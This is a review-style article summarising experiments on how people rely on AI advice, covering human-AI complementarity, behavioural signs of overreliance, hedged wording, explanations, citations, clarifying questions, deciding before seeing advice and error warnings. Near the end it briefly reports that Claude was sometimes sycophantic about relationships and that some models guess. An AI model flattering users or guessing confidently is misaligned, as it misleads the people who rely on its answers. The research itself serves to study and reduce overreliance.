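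Good collaboration here means a good outcome for the time and effort spent. Complementarity is a different standard, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. In the car-buying experiment, people using AI search chose between the first four pairs about as accurately as people using ordinary search, in half the time. That was good collaboration whether or not the AI could have done better alone. If someone spends an evening with a chatbot and finds a slightly better kettle than either would have picked alone, they have achieved complementarity, but inefficiently.

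### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most involved older kinds of AI than chatbots. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

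That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
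| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. The kind of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

The overall pattern also holds for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on it. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had also tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and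 the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

These averages are less discouraging for everyday advice than they look. Users often don't know whether they or the AI would do better alone, so they can't reliably choose the better option. Even an AI working alone depends on someone to give it the facts, as the British medical trial showed.

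### Is working with AI a separate skill?

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated how well each of 667 people could solve problems alone and with an AI, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. These were distinct abilities, so someone who solves problems well alone isn't necessarily good at working with AI. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23.

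The researchers call these gains synergy, but the gains are only relative to the person working alone, so they don't establish complementarity. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that comparing people with and without AI can't show whether the AI added to their work or replaced it.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at working out what others think and know, an ability called theory of mind, did better when working with AI but not when working alone. This ability might help a user realise what the chatbot doesn't know, such as how suddenly a headache began. The quality of the AI's replies also varied with how well the user was taking another's perspective at that moment. Differences in education can't easily explain changes within one conversation. These are associations, and they don't show that teaching people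 to take the chatbot's perspective would improve their results.

### What overreliance looks like on screen

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people used their mouse and keyboard. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, used a GPT-4 chatbot for three kinds of task. They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and gathered information for a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 false facts about Copenhagen, and to defend them if challenged.

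A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. Software then divided the records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones together. Some groups came mainly from people with high or low overreliance, and Liu and colleagues identified five patterns in them:

| Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
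| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Read through the task at the start |
| Ranking | Switched between the chatbot and the task for each item | Read the chatbot's reply, then ranked the items alone |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Edited particular words and sentences |
| Ranking | Paused, then wrote and rewrote a message to the chatbot | No matching pattern |

The last pattern, which appeared in nine people, is the most surprising because hesitation sounds like a sign of care. These participants doubted the answer, but they took their doubts to the chatbot that had made the error. Some raised good objections, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One disagreed with the chatbot's ranking and discussed it with the chatbot until, in the participant's words, it "convinced me".

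The link between pasting and overreliance is partly built into the measure. For the trip task, overreliance meant the share of the 20 false facts that ended up in a participant's plan, so anyone who pasted more of the chatbot's text was likely to score higher. Time pressure may have encouraged both, since the researchers made the tasks hard to finish in 15 minutes without the chatbot, which they also told participants to use. Each pattern appeared in only one or two tasks. Pasting can also be reasonable, since a person copying a correct address has no reason to rewrite it. Frequent pasting is therefore a reason to recheck the answer, but it doesn't prove that the user was careless.

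### Understanding the problem before asking for the answer

Several participants with low overreliance formed their own ideas before using the chatbot's answer. One asked the chatbot what conditions were like on the moon and how each item could be used there, then ranked the items. Some with high overreliance asked for the ranking straight away and mostly kept it.

Kamada and colleagues noticed something similar when 12 participants judged ten loan applications each, first alone and then with ChatGPT. The participants were right 54.2% of the time alone and 53.3% with the chatbot, whose own recommendations were right 49.2% of the time. The researchers had chosen five applications that should be accepted and five that should be rejected, so random guesses would have been right about 50% of the time.

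Three people did better with the chatbot than either they or it did alone. They asked more often about the background to the decision, such as typical salaries in the United States, where the applicants lived. One had the chatbot convert dollars into yen to get a better sense of the amounts. Background questions like these made up 44.5%, 17.9% and 35.0% of their messages, compared with 14.1% across all participants.

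This evidence is only suggestive. Each person made ten decisions, so a single lucky guess adds ten percentage points to their score, and a few of the 12 might have beaten both scores by chance. But the habit makes sense, because someone who knows the typical salary can better judge a recommendation based on it. It also fits the moon example, where people likewise used the chatbot to understand the problem before asking it for an answer or settling on one.

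### When taking part helps

If active users tend to do better, giving people more to do might improve the result. In *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to answer customers' questions about iPhones, using a document that contained the correct information. Each person wrote one answer with the document alone and three with help from GPT-4. One version of the help was an ordinary chat, another suggested messages to send, and the third began with key sentences from the document.

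In a second experiment, 106 other people compared pairs of these answers and some that GPT-4 had written by itself. The researchers converted their choices into ratings with an average of 1,500. These are the ratings from before the judges learned who or what had written each answer:

| How the answer was written | All answers | Best seven answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 1,592 | 1,592 |
| Person and GPT-4, with suggested messages | 1,525 | 1,645 |
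| Person alone | 1,501 | 1,617 |
| Person and GPT-4, ordinary chat | 1,486 | 1,639 |
| Person and GPT-4, with key sentences | 1,467 | 1,623 |

Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve people's answers. GPT-4 alone had the highest average, though the differences were small enough to be mostly due to chance. Song and colleagues then compared the best seven answers from each group. GPT-4 had written only seven, so this compared the best seven of 31 human answers with all of GPT-4's. People using the ordinary chat or the suggested messages significantly outperformed GPT-4 on this comparison, but even people without AI scored higher than GPT-4.

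If the answers were equally good, the quickest method was the most efficient. Participants spent an average of 73 minutes on the experiment, while GPT-4 can write an answer in seconds.

People who made more edits tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.40. Editing may improve an answer, or better writers may edit more. In a pilot study, 37% of the chatbot's replies were unhelpful or meaningless, and participants often assumed that it had already seen the question and the document. For the main experiment, the researchers gave it both in advance, and more than 90% of its replies answered the request. They made other changes too, but providing the missing information probably explains much of the improvement.

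He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, provide better evidence about cause because they controlled how much people could take part. Their 248 participants used an AI agent to handle six simulated errands. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

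On average, taking part made no significant difference. The agent completed 54% of the errands correctly without any help and 56% when people took part in both stages. But the effect varied between errands:

- To exchange currency, the agent had to make two transactions, but its plan combined them into one step. It never succeeded with this plan. When people could edit the plan, it succeeded about 11% of the time.
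- The plan for setting an alarm was already correct. Letting people edit it reduced the success rate from about 92% to 78%.
- For a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%.

People helped when there was a fault they could find and fix, and did harm when they changed a plan that was already right. They were poor at telling the two apart. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted any given flawed plan. Taking part didn't make people better at judging which plans to trust, and it required more mental effort. Those who took part in both stages also spent longer on the study, and the researchers paid them for an extra ten minutes.

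GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes. If more of their plans are correct from the start, unnecessary editing could become a larger share of the harm.

### Who decides the details

A user can direct a conversation and still leave many decisions to the chatbot. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a method for measuring this. CoTrace uses a language model to break the goal of a conversation into small requirements, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. It then traces who introduced each requirement and whether something the other side said or did had prompted it.

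Kim and colleagues applied the method to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People contributed 75% to 89% of the goal-setting overall, which fits the finding that users led most Claude conversations. But the AI introduced 38% of the individual requirements in planning and 47% in data analysis. For example, someone might choose the city and budget for a holiday, while the chatbot decides that the hotel should be near the station.

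Vague instructions leave the AI to decide more of the requirements. In an experiment with simulated users, the AI introduced 31% of the requirements under normal conditions and 70% when the users could be vague. The experiment shows cause and effect more clearly than the real conversations do, but simulated users may not behave like real ones.

The number of requirements in a session did not correlate with the quality of the result, so more detail didn't generally improve the work, whoever added it. For personal decisions, however, a general measure of quality could miss a bad fit, such as an itinerary full of excellent museums for someone who dislikes museums.

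People may not notice how much the AI has decided. Ten participants planned a trip with a chatbot and rated how much each side had contributed. After seeing the CoTrace analysis, they lowered their ratings of their own share in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The analysis may have influenced their ratings, but nine of the ten said it had shown them something they hadn't noticed.

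### People who would rather not decide

Some people prefer to leave decisions to others, a tendency called buck-passing. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, tested whether it affects how people use AI advice. They had 810 volunteers fill in a questionnaire about how they make decisions, then judge whether ten statements about food, such as that pregnant women should eat for two, were facts or myths. Participants could click to see ChatGPT's verdict and click again for an explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong.

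People who scored high for buck-passing looked at the verdict for 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for people who scored low. High scorers also spent less time on the explanations, while people who scored high for vigilance, a tendency to gather and weigh information carefully, spent more. These differences in time were small. Each point on either 12-point scale went with a difference of about half a second, and people spent an average of 14 seconds on an explanation.

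The link between buck-passing and looking at the verdict also weakened, and was no longer clearly significant, once Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI. High and low buck-passers were about equally accurate, at 68% and 71%. Decision-making style is therefore a weak guide to whether someone will rely too much on a chatbot.

Whether people looked at the verdict was a much better guide to their accuracy:

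| | Accuracy after looking | Accuracy without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict was right | 90% | 84% |
| Verdict was wrong | 23% | 57% |

Participants chose when to look, so they may have looked mainly when they were unsure. Uncertainty alone can't easily explain the 23%, since someone guessing between fact and myth would be right half the time. The wrong verdicts probably misled many people, though some may already have believed the myths.

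### Two conversations about one fridge-freezer

An invented example shows how these findings could apply to a purchase. Someone who wants a fridge-freezer for an unheated garage asks a chatbot for the best cheap one. It recommends a popular model and praises its low running costs. The buyer asks whether it is reliable, reads that it is, and orders it. In January the frozen food thaws because the appliance wasn't designed for such a cold room.

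The second buyer says that the garage falls to about 3°C in winter, the space is 60 cm wide and the budget is £350. Before asking for a recommendation, they ask how the cold might affect a fridge-freezer, and learn that many models need a minimum room temperature. The chatbot then suggests two models. The buyer notices that the advice is based on their wanting a large freezer and corrects that point, but keeps the rest. They look up the minimum temperature in each manual, find that one model is unsuitable and buy the other.

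| What the second buyer did | Related finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the cold garage | Song and colleagues' chatbot gave more useful replies once it had the question and document | Comparison with a pilot study that differed in other ways |
| Asked about the problem first | The three people who beat both scores in Kamada and colleagues' study asked more background questions | Correlation, with only 12 participants |
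| Noticed an assumption | Vague instructions led the AI to add more requirements in Kim and colleagues' experiment | Cause and effect, but with simulated users |
| Corrected one fault and kept the rest | Editing helped with a flawed plan and spoiled a correct one in He and colleagues' experiment | Cause and effect, in simulated errands |
| Used the manual to check | Some of Liu and colleagues' participants took their doubts only to the chatbot and accepted its errors | Correlation |

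With better luck, the first buyer's chatbot might have asked where the fridge-freezer would stand, or suggested a model that works in the cold. The second conversation also takes longer, perhaps 15 minutes instead of two, which is worthwhile for a £350 appliance but not for a £3 ice-cube tray.

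## Experiments that change the answer: uncertainty, explanations and sources

The buyer who looked up each manual did most of the work of catching a mistake. Developers can take on some of that work by having the chatbot express uncertainty, give reasons or link to sources. Each feature can change how often people follow wrong advice and how often they follow right advice. Expressing uncertainty and linking to good sources have reduced overreliance in some experiments, while explanations tend to make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

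### Wording that admits doubt

The simplest way to admit doubt is to open an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

One group saw the answers as they were. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. These are the shares of questions that people got right:

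| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

Both hedges helped people reject wrong answers but made them less accurate when the answer was right, by 3 points for the first-person hedge and 12 for the impersonal one. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has stronger effects, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. People without AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong, so the hedges undid only part of the harm from wrong answers.

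People in the first-person group also rejected more unhedged wrong answers. A system that often admits doubt may make people warier of all its answers. This group was also less willing to use the system again. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. A chatbot that hedged mainly on its weaker answers should do better.

Small changes in phrasing can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". All the percentages the paper lists are multiples of four, so each is probably based on about 25 judgements and is only approximate.

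### What models know and what readers think they know

A model can hedge in the right places only if it has an internal signal that separates its good answers from its bad ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared that signal with what readers could tell from the text. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer. Participants saw the answer with the model's usual explanation and estimated the chance that it was right.

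In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models gave the right answer a higher probability about 75% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 78% on trivia. Readers rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

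In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their real confidence. Readers gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer. The researchers then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, to simulate a chatbot that hedges when it should. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

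However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that an answer about physics is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right, and Steyvers and colleagues asked them to use only their own knowledge and the model's reply. At home, someone who gets a hedged answer about an account's withdrawal rules could call the bank to find out the right one.

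### Numbers, marks and reasons for doubt

Developers could also show the model's confidence as a number, but this can backfire if the model is overconfident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw only a model's answer went from 63% to 69% correct, and their average confidence rose from 67% to 78%. People who also saw the model's stated confidence improved by about as much, from 62% to 70%, but their own confidence rose from 69% to 85%.

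More detailed marks have not clearly helped either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports a trial in which 192 people answered eight medical questions, half of them with wrong AI answers. Marking each word by how uncertain the model was raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with similar rises for right and wrong answers. Perhaps people assumed that the many unmarked words were reliable. Separate scores for each step of the reasoning left agreement unchanged, but people checked less, clicking on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any scores. No format improved accuracy. Red highlighting worked better in the car-buying experiment, where it often fell on the one wrong figure that mattered.

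*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) points out that expressing uncertainty as a number also gives the reader nothing to look up. Its method finds where a claim and the evidence agree or conflict, then has the model describe how those agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. For example, if a chatbot reported that two websites gave different deadlines for a tax return, the user would know to check the deadline.

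The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* presents this method and a trial of it, first published as *Show me the evidence*. In the trial, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, each with the AI's certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open. They chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read why the model was more or less certain, and another read why it had reached its verdict.

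| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the model's uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Reasons for its verdict | 76% | 39% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The reasons given for the model's uncertainty were sometimes baffling. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false, but the explanation described a headline denying the claim as partly supporting it, because the headline repeated some of the claim's words. That may accurately describe why the model was uncertain, but it gives a reader little to act on. All participants could also read the evidence themselves, so the explanations may have added less.

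### Why explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers

An explanation can in principle let the reader spot a bad argument, but wrong answers come with fluent reasons too, and many readers take the presence of reasons as a sign of quality. Length alone can also make an answer seem better. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling which were right.

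In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
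|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to three sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Without any support, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions with surprising answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept both, but the increase was larger for right answers, so this doesn't show that explanations made people worse judges. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers when the AI was wrong, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

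Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. For the Brazil question, the wrong answer was "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it was consistent or missing. The reader could see the fault without special knowledge, as with the maze path that crossed a wall. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues to the remaining errors.

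### Sources that people can read

Links to sources were the only feature in that experiment that both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. When there was no explanation, people opened a link only 28% of the time. That could still account for the whole ten-point drop in following wrong answers if a little over a third of those who opened one changed their minds. Many participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source.

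The experiment's conditions favoured sources. The links were real, and the pages tended to be accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong, so reading one could expose the mistake. In the broadcasters' audit, however, almost a third of chatbots' answers had serious sourcing problems. Some of Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' participants also treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility, which would mislead them if the pages didn't support the answer.

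People read more of the evidence when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, the two documents opened inside the same page, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Only three of the 208 never opened any. The task asked people to judge the AI's verdicts, so they had more reason to look than someone asking about a recipe. Explanations reduced reading here too. The group without them opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% for the groups that had them. People evidently feel less need to read the evidence when they have a summary of it.

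### When a citation supports a wrong answer

Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing to people who do read them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. The study's system, CORA, searched clinical guidelines and a textbook, then answered with the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout and cited the passages it used.

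Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources so that a source's reputation wouldn't influence the physicians.

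CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Overall, RAIR (the share of their own errors that they corrected when the advice was right) was 64.3%, and RSR (the share of their own right answers that they kept when it was wrong) was 64.6%. But the figures differed sharply depending on whether they thought that at least one citation supported the advice:

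| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Paying attention to citations was sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of questions when most of the physicians rating it found a supporting citation, and on 66% when they did not. A physician who gives weight to apparent support will correct many errors, but will also give up some right answers for wrong ones, because some cited passages cover the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. A patient who asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol could make the same mistake if the cited leaflet describes the medicine at length but never mentions alcohol.

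The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the change. No group saw the answers without citations. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it plausible may have judged the passages more generously. The two RSR figures rest on only 23 and 25 decisions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' more common mistake was resisting right advice. They kept a wrong answer, or changed it to another wrong one, in 61 cases where CORA was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 cases where CORA was wrong. The paper stresses the danger of wrong answers that appear well supported, and in medicine, giving up a right answer in a few cases could still do more harm than the more common mistake.

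Physicians are also not typical chatbot users. They were right about 71% of the time on their own, and their training helped them judge the passages. Someone without medical training would probably find it harder to notice that a passage doesn't settle the main point, but would also have fewer right answers to give up.

### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be open about how confident it is, avoid flattering people, and not encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, someone learning to code may not want Claude to write a program for them, even if a person who only needs a working program may be happy with that.

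The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike the usual tests, this ranking places a wrong answer below no answer. They also instruct models not to be sycophantic or encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

These rules describe what the companies want, but measurements show that models don't always follow them. Claude was sometimes sycophantic about relationships, and some leading models often guess. Even perfect compliance wouldn't guarantee appropriate reliance, since participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study answered no better when the wording matched the model's confidence.

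### The cost of making people doubt everything

A feature that makes people more suspicious of every answer will reduce overreliance and increase underreliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions from an American law school entrance test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. Some saw ordinary advice, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as an argument that never stated the answer outright.

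| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. In a second task, where people estimated the number of beans in a jar, no version significantly improved it. Leaving out the final figure in that task made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to move at all towards good advice, perhaps because they had to finish the calculation themselves.

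The value of such a trade depends on how often the advice is right. Highlighting made people follow wrong advice less often, by 18 percentage points, and right advice less often, by 14, though the second drop could be due to chance. Suppose both effects are real and a user disagrees with a chatbot 100 times. If the chatbot is right in 50 of those cases, highlighting stops the user from following nine wrong answers and makes them reject seven right ones. If it is right in 90, highlighting stops them from following about two wrong answers and makes them reject about 13 right ones. Highlighting would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a question about a drug dose, but probably not of one about which kettle to buy.

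## Experiments that change what the user does: questions, timing, warnings and second opinions

Developers can try to change what users do before they accept an answer, rather than changing the answer itself. Researchers have tested chatbots that ask questions first, advice that appears only after people have decided, warnings about errors, answers that end with a hint, and second advisers. Some of these measures made people follow fewer wrong answers, but gains in overall accuracy were small or inconsistent. Questions from the chatbot also led people to spend less time reading the answer.

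### When the chatbot asks first

Users often leave out facts that a chatbot needs, so an obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask for them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how such questions affect the way people read the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, from a set of six that included renting a flat, buying earbuds for cycling and arranging a dinner for friends. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the description left open. In one part, the person needed a smart lock within a week but could fit it themselves or have someone else do it.

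The chatbot answered half of the participants immediately. It first asked the others about their preferences on two of the three parts, then gave answers that followed those preferences. Each participant received three answers that the researchers had prepared in advance. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan that let them do so but broke another requirement by taking two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the two. They then accepted the answer unchanged or asked for changes.

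| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in naming the fault. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, although they did not trust the assistant more in general. They may have read faster partly because they had already seen the options in the questions.

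People missed faults more often on points the chatbot's questions had covered. They accepted 60% of answers with a fault on one of those points, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere, and named the fault in 23% of cases compared with 37%. Each of the 18 planted faults appeared equally often on covered and uncovered points, so the gap isn't explained by some faults being harder to spot. People who got no questions accepted 39% of faulty answers, which is close to the 43%, so most of the extra acceptance came from points the chatbot had asked about.

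Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or that a paragraph based on the user's own choice may seem well considered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The second would also explain why people accepted more correct answers. Without questions, the chatbot chose randomly between the open options, so people had good reason to ask for something else.

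After the experiment, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong had kept it in 90% of cases, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%).

Chatbots can still have good reason to ask questions. The researchers fixed the number of faulty answers, but in ordinary use a good question should prevent some. At the acceptance rates in the table, people would accept fewer faulty answers overall if questions cut the share of faulty answers by more than a quarter (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75), for example from 20% to below 15%. Asking how suddenly a headache began could plausibly achieve that, but asking whether someone prefers a black or silver lock could not.

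### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that prompt analytical thinking, such as having people decide for themselves before the AI's recommendation appears. In choices about nutrition, these features reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

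Buçinca and colleagues combined the results for several designs, so it is hard to tell which of them worked. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested two designs separately in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). Participants looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person, as a shop assistant does when checking a customer's ID. The AI was a face-recognition program, not a chatbot, and was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

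In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it 26.5% of the time, and they followed advice more often when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues conclude that this happened whether the advice was correct or incorrect, but in their figures the increase came mainly from correct advice.

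Giving people control over the advice did not significantly change their accuracy. People who hadn't asked for the AI's verdict did best when it was wrong but missed useful help when it was right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People ask when they are unsure, which gives them less reason to resist the answer. Asking itself probably didn't make them more trusting. Turning to a chatbot only when stuck therefore reduces how often a person relies on it, but gives little protection on the questions they do ask.

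A second version of the experiment always showed its 77 participants the verdict and let them request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 12.6% of the pairs, apparently when they doubted the verdict. After seeing the score, they were more likely to reject a correct verdict. A percentage alone may have given them too little reason to drop their doubts.

In the final experiment, 86 people worked in three ways, one of which was without any advice. In another, the AI's verdict appeared beside the photographs. In the third, people decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, after which they could change their answer. These are the errors as shares of all decisions:

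| | Verdict shown at once | Decide first, see verdict if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake independently and saw no verdict | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

People who decided first ended up sharing the AI's mistakes more often than those who didn't (2.82% versus 2.12%). Deciding first appears to have more than halved overreliance, to 0.90%, because that figure leaves out people who made the same mistake on their own, while the 2.12% includes them. When people's own mistake matched the AI's, nothing prompted them to look again. The difference in total errors was small enough to be due to chance.

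Someone who has misread a contract and believes they can leave early will get no warning if a chatbot misreads it too. Deciding before seeing the advice also doesn't stop people from giving way when it contradicts them. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study all answered the logic questions first but still followed more than half of the wrong advice when it was shown in its ordinary form.

### Warnings about AI errors

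Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such messages in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants imagined being clinicians who diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

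The table shows how often people misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Errors with AI | Errors after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
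| 2 | AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and wrong | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right. The evidence for this wording is weak, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The general warning worked in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. People with the AI's help, warned or not, made at least eight times as many errors on these samples as people working alone.

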